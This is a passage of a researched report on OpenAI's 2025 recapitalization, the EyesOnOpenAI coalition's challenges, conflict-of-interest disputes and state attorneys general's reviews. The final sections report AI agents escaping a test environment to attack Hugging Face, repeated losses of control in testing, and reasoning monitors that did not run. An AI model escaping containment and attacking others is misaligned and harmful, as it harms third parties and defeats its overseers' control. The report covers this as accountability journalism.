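OpenAI clearly met only one demand, the petitioners' minimum value for the nonprofit's stake, and it did so only because the company's value had risen. When the petitioners set the minimum, OpenAI was reportedly valued at $300 billion, so a 26 percent stake would have been worth $78 billion, which is below the minimum. However, the minimum came from Musk's bid, which was meant to buy control as well, and the nonprofit did not sell control.

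The stake was also larger than the one OpenAI had reportedly been considering. In January 2025, press reports put that smaller stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain calculates as 9 to 19 percent of the company, depending on the valuation used. The nonprofit would also have lost control under that plan.

### The case for the deal

Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General, 2025), he described a "robust investigation" lasting a year and a half and said he had won concessions that would keep the charitable assets devoted to their intended purpose, prioritize safety and keep OpenAI in California. Keeping OpenAI in the state matters for jobs and taxes but has little to do with whether the charity got a fair deal.

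Jennings made a fuller case in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025), which credited her and Bonta with prompting OpenAI to abandon its original plan. She had then pressed for the safety mission to come before profit, for the nonprofit to keep control, and for the nonprofit to be treated fairly, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology. The PBC must give the nonprofit the staff help and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge.

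Taylor argued that the charity would have more to spend on philanthropy as OpenAI succeeded, because its shares in the company would be worth more. He announced an initial commitment of $25 billion for curing diseases and for technical work to make society more resilient to AI's risks. He also called the arrangement the strongest "mission-focused governance" in the industry.

The recapitalization was a clear improvement on the December 2024 plan, and Not For Private Gain called the improvement "substantial." But the same signatories considered the deal a significant downgrade from the 2019 structure, in which the nonprofit had authority over the management of the whole business and the right to govern artificial general intelligence once OpenAI built it. The signatories had wanted the nonprofit to keep control and got part of that, while the coalition had wanted the assets out of the reach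 of OpenAI's leadership and got almost nothing toward that goal.

### Praise for Bonta and objections to the outcome

The San Francisco Foundation reported in its news round-up on the deal that the coalition "commended" Bonta for listening and for "demonstrating a commitment to enforcing fiduciary duties and addressing conflicts of interest." Fiduciary duties are directors' legal obligations to be loyal and careful. The coalition was still concerned about "the lack of nonprofit independence and how OpenAI's assets were valued."

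The coalition's leaders were blunter in interviews. Judith Bell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief impact officer, told Johnson and Sumagaysay, "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here." She worried about people serving on both boards and about other start-ups copying OpenAI to avoid taxes. Aguilar said the nonprofit was still under the influence of the company it was supposed to oversee, and that "nothing today tells us that anything meaningful has changed."

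Aguilar was too dismissive if he meant the deal as a whole. Bonta's new rights and the rule that directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions were real changes from the December plan. Aguilar had a better case on whether the people in charge were independent. OpenAI had said that all the nonprofit's current directors would serve on the PBC's board, some of them as observers. A nonprofit director who wanted to discipline the PBC's board would therefore usually be disciplining colleagues, and often the director's own conduct would be at issue too. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, expected the safety committee to have a "pretty active role" on paper, but he told Johnson and Sumagaysay that much would depend on who sat on it and how close they were to OpenAI.

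### Did anyone independent check the price?

In July 2026, Aguilar and Bracy wrote that "no independent appraiser confirmed the Foundation received fair value" for what it gave up. They warned prospective investors in OpenAI that a court or regulator could therefore order the company to transfer more equity to the nonprofit. Others claim that both attorneys general hired financial advisers who confirmed the deal was fair. The official documents don't fully support either claim.

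The Delaware Department of Justice retained the investment bank Moelis & Company as an "independent financial advisor" to analyze the transaction. The department's announcement contains no valuation and does not report what Moelis concluded. Readers can only guess that Moelis did not find the terms plainly unfair, since Jennings had named fair financial treatment of the nonprofit as one of her main concerns and then let the deal proceed.

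The evidence for California is weaker. The memorandum refers to Attorney General Bonta's "advisors" without naming them or describing any of them as financial. His promise not to object is based on what OpenAI told him, including that the recapitalization was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. In the final paragraph, he adds that he is "expressly and solely relying" on OpenAI's information and representations. He may have tested the figures privately, but the memorandum doesn't record that he did.

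Aguilar and Bracy therefore overstated their case if they meant that no independent expert examined the deal. They were right that neither state had publicly confirmed the price through an independent appraisal, which the coalition had been requesting since January 2025. Such an appraisal would have to value both the warrant and the lost right to profits above the caps, and OpenAI has kept the terms of both confidential. The coalition was still asking Bonta for a third-party valuation in 2026, according to the Economic Security Project.

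### "A drawer on Sam Altman's desk"

After the deal, Aguilar focused on what the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would do with its wealth. In the Chronicle of Philanthropy in January 2026, he asked whether it was a real foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk." By then the Foundation shared all but one of its directors with the company. He doubted that essentially the same people could both pursue a charitable mission and maximize profits. He also feared that other founders would see nonprofit status as a "temporary convenience" to drop once their organizations became valuable.

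Bell compared the Foundation with the health-care foundations of the 1990s, whose boards were separate from the companies their money came from. Some observers instead compared it with Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls a large drug company and funds research from its shares. Critics replied that the Danish foundation has a fully independent board and a long record of large, predictable grants.

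Don Howard, head of the James Irvine Foundation, a coalition member, called the OpenAI Foundation's first grants "embarrassingly small." In December 2025, the Foundation announced $40.5 million in grants to more than 200 nonprofits, or about 0.03 percent of its $130 billion in assets. Most large private foundations must pay out 5 percent of their assets each year, which would be $6.5 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, but it is exempt because it is legally a public charity. Most of its wealth is in shares of one private company, which are harder to spend than cash, but OpenAI also declined to give a timetable for the $25 billion it had promised.

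PICO California, another coalition member, received a $450,000 grant with no restrictions on advocacy beyond the usual rules for charities. Its director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, said the group would stay in the coalition and keep pressing the OpenAI Foundation to give more.

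## How has the coalition tried to have the deal enforced or reopened?

In 2026, the coalition tried to show that OpenAI was not honoring its deal with Bonta, or had obtained the deal by withholding facts. The coalition wrote to Bonta twice in May, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales in the United States. In October, it published a report card on OpenAI. Bonta sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by the company's AI agents, but the suit did not concern charitable assets.

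The coalition needed new facts because Bonta had promised not to object to the recapitalization. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) made that promise conditional on OpenAI having disclosed everything material to his review, and on no later change in its business making that information out of date. If OpenAI hid something important, Bonta could argue that the promise no longer binds him. He can't cancel the memorandum on his own, because ending it requires both sides' written consent. It also contains no procedure for undoing a completed recapitalization.

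### The May 6 letter and the Musk trial

Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit, in which he accused OpenAI and Altman of breaking their commitment to keep it a nonprofit, went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. On May 6, while the trial was still under way, the coalition announced a new letter to Bonta. According to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), the letter raised three concerns based on the trial evidence:

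- OpenAI's leaders had judged its governance structure by what they personally stood to gain.
- The trial record showed a lack of accounting for the nonprofit's assets, and OpenAI may have diverted some of them to enrich investors.
- Altman's text messages with two Microsoft executives, Kevin Scott and Satya Nadella, raised the question of whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board.

The concern about Microsoft matters most for the deal because the nonprofit's main remaining power is to choose the PBC's directors. That power protects the public much less if a large investor chose the people who hold it. But the coalition did not quote the messages in its announcement. It also presented the diversion of assets only as a possibility, and the missing accounts justify asking for an accounting but don't prove that anyone took money.

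The coalition asked Bonta for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public, with the nonprofit receiving whatever it was still owed. It also asked him to evaluate whether the Foundation's governance, and its compliance with the memorandum, protected the assets against conflicts of interest. Aguilar said there was growing evidence that OpenAI had "withheld important facts" when it sought Bonta's approval, which would be directly relevant to the condition in the memorandum.

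The coalition valued the nonprofit's assets at $180 billion or more. The Foundation has since reported $167 billion, according to a New York Times article excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Both figures measure what the nonprofit owns, not what it gave up, so they don't show whether it got a fair price in 2025.

Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on May 18, twelve days after the coalition's announcement. A nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that he had missed the three-year deadline for filing his claims, and the judge accepted the finding, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The judge said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding on the deadline, Fortune (2026) reported. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI's founders had misused Musk's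 donations to enrich themselves, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. The verdict therefore neither supports nor refutes the coalition's letter. Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS.

Some of the testimony was more favorable to OpenAI. Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for AI models to be delayed and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the transcript in its September update, found this encouraging but noted that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted.

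Testimony from Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, fits the coalition's criticism better. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety." He had been asked whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so he may not have meant to describe its full role. Still, under the memorandum the nonprofit is also supposed to supervise the PBC's safety decisions.

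### The Cerebras contract

About a week after the verdict, the coalition wrote to Bonta again, this time about OpenAI's agreement to buy computing hardware and infrastructure from the chip company Cerebras Systems. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that Cerebras's website listed Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, director Adam D'Angelo and co-founder Ilya Sutskever as investors. The coalition called these holdings "evidence of self-dealing." It asked Bonta to investigate the contract, compel OpenAI to hand over documents about the conflicts, and determine whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office.

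The coalition cited section 5233 of the California Corporations Code, which restricts deals between a charity and a business in which one of the charity's directors has a material financial interest. Such a deal can still be lawful, for instance if directors without a stake approve it with full knowledge and the terms are fair to the charity. The section probably does not apply directly. It was written for charities incorporated in California, while OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and the buyer was presumably the for-profit business. Of the four investors, only Altman and D'Angelo were OpenAI directors.

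The coalition also argued that the holdings triggered OpenAI's policy on disclosing financial ties. This argument may be more useful to Bonta, because OpenAI promised him in the memorandum that it would have "robust" conflict-of-interest policies. Not For Private Gain could not tell whether OpenAI had kept that promise, because the company has not published the details of its policy.

The charge that OpenAI withheld the contract from Bonta conflicts with the coalition's own later account, in which OpenAI signed the contract about two months after the memorandum. OpenAI could have concealed negotiations or existing stakes in October 2025, but not a signed contract. Russell reports no response from OpenAI, and the company does not appear to have answered either of the May letters publicly.

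### The SEC letter and Class N stock

The coalition next tried to use OpenAI's planned initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public. In their July 22 commentary, Aguilar and Bracy wrote that the coalition had urged the SEC to make OpenAI disclose each of its governance risks and what they could cost investors. They argued that the SEC had a duty to "pause or condition" the offering until OpenAI did so. They also worried about SEC proposals that would require less disclosure from companies with higher valuations.

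Their main example was the nonprofit's Class N stock, which lets it choose the PBC's board regardless of how many ordinary shares it owns. In most companies, shareholders elect the directors, but someone who bought a tenth of the PBC's ordinary shares could not appoint any.

An IPO would not end this arrangement by itself. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the PBC generally needs the nonprofit's written approval to create new shares that vote on directors, except for some shares issued in acquisitions. The nonprofit's board can also give up its Class N stock. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit would keep its powers after an offering, and that the Safety and Security Committee would keep its contractual rights.

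Aguilar and Bracy overstated the nonprofit's power when they wrote that it has "sole authority" over safety and security decisions. The PBC makes many of those decisions, and the nonprofit's committee can block them. But OpenAI has not publicly defined which decisions count as safety and security, so investors can't tell how often the nonprofit could stop a profitable product.

The coalition told Bonta that the nonprofit was too weak to supervise OpenAI, then warned investors that it was strong enough to hurt their returns. These claims seem to conflict, but they are compatible if the nonprofit has large formal powers that its current directors are reluctant to use. A different board, or a court, could then suddenly change how OpenAI operates. The SEC could make OpenAI disclose that risk, but it doesn't enforce charity law and could not give the nonprofit the independent board the coalition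 wants.

Other officials had already asked the SEC for closer scrutiny. On May 12, a group of state attorneys general led by Montana's Austin Knudsen accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing," according to Columbia Gorge News. Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* reported that they wanted conflicts of interest and executives' transactions on the public record before the offering. They were concerned about investors, including state pension funds, rather than the charity.

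OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for the offering in June 2026, but its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, later told staff that it would not go public until 2027. It was aiming for a valuation of $1 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, and had not confirmed a date or stock exchange as of mid-September, according to El Tiempo Latino's *OpenAI aplaza su salida a bolsa a 2027* (2026). The newspaper described the delay in the context of an industry debate about how fast to develop AI and did not connect it to the coalition, but the delay gives Bonta more time to order a valuation before new shareholders buy in.

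### The October report card

The *OpenAI Report Card* appeared around the first anniversary of the deal. It refers to the May letter to Bonta as something "we wrote," which identifies it as the work of EyesOnOpenAI. It concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements on nonprofit control and board governance "but not the intent." On AI safety, it said that OpenAI had removed safety from its mission and had since dismantled safety teams.

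The coalition counted only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who were not also on the PBC's board, Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher appointed on September 9. Before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain had found that Kolter was the only one. It also confirmed that David Vélez and Robin Vince, two finance executives appointed in July, had joined both boards.

Christiano joined nearly seven weeks before the deadline, though the coalition said OpenAI had added him "at the last minute." The coalition also suspected a public relations move, because OpenAI was being criticized for a major safety failure at the time. That may be partly true, but Christiano, a safety researcher, is well suited to a nonprofit whose strongest powers concern safety.

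The coalition may have missed a better objection. It described the memorandum as requiring OpenAI to "add" a director, and accepted that Christiano's appointment met this requirement. But the California Attorney General's text requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. "Current" could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, in which case OpenAI had to take an existing director off the PBC's board, and appointing a newcomer was not enough. It could also mean a director at the end of the year, in which case Christiano qualifies.

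The coalition also listed directors' financial ties to companies that deal with OpenAI. It cited the Cerebras contract, which it put at $20 billion, Altman's stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, a fusion company that was discussing power sales to OpenAI, and Taylor's position as chief executive of Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. Russell supports the claim about who invested in Cerebras. Not For Private Gain similarly found that most directors had business ties that could affect their judgment. Vélez and Vince, for example, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. These ties establish conflicts of interest, but to prove self-dealing Bonta would also need to know who approved each deal and on what terms.

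The safety section is less reliable. The coalition wrote in its summary that OpenAI had dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but the details it gave spread the closures over roughly two years, and OpenAI closed two of the teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024. The coalition's claim about the mission also needs qualifying. Not For Private Gain found no public change to the mission since the recapitalization and rated OpenAI compliant on that point. Both groups can be right if OpenAI changed how it describes its mission in public documents but didn't change the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which is the version the memorandum protects.

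In its September update, Not For Private Gain rated 20 of OpenAI's commitments to California and Delaware:

| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Class N control, headquarters in California |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Advance notice to Bonta, training for directors |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Uncertain or to be determined | 3 | Conflict-of-interest policies, first annual public report |
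| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Independent directors, resources for the nonprofit, mission-only safety decisions |

These ratings are more cautious than the coalition's and cover more of the agreement, but they don't come from a neutral party. Two of the update's five signatories work at Encode, which organized an open letter with EyesOnOpenAI in 2025. The many "presumed" ratings show how little outsiders can check. For instance, OpenAI has not published the agreement that requires the PBC to supply the nonprofit with staff and technology.

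### Bonta's investigation and lawsuit

In their July commentary, Aguilar and Bracy wrote that Bonta's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI in reply to their public-records request. They did not say what the investigation was about. It was probably not about OpenAI's most serious safety incident, which the company had disclosed only the day before the commentary appeared. It may concern charitable assets, but the coalition has offered no evidence for that.

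In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Bonta later opened a formal investigation into the attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). That week he said publicly that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, according to Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026).

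California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC in mid-November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested models in a flawed environment even though it knew they were dangerous. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it gave him little beyond public information and redacted messages in response to his subpoenas.

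Not For Private Gain quotes OpenAI as acknowledging that the monitors meant to read the models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident." OpenAI called the attack a potential "warning shot" and said the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee would oversee its investigation. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, the company also wrote to California's governor supporting stronger safety rules, including independent audits.

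Bonta's lawsuit is very different from the one that the San Francisco Foundation and its fellow petitioners had requested:

| | Lawsuit the coalition wanted | Lawsuit Bonta filed |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Charitable trust | Unfair competition and public nuisance |
| Alleged wrong | Using a charity's property for private gain | Misleading and endangering the public |
| Remedy | Accounting, valuation and transfer of assets to independent charities | Orders to end the danger, plus civil penalties |

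California's unfair-competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and a public nuisance is a condition that harms a whole community. Bonta could bring the same claims against an AI company that had never been a charity. He doesn't need to show who owns OpenAI's technology or whether the nonprofit received a fair price, and winning would not make the Foundation's board more independent. Any penalties the Foundation itself had to pay would come out of the charitable assets the coalition wants to protect.

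The attack could still matter to the coalition's case. OpenAI promised Bonta that the PBC's directors would consider only the mission in safety decisions, and Not For Private Gain cites the attack as a reason to doubt that they did. It reports that OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that stopping the tests "was not required." If commercial pressure explains that decision, Bonta might also have a claim under the memorandum. He reserved his rights when he signed it, and any dispute over its terms would go to San Francisco Superior Court, where he has already filed the cybersecurity case.
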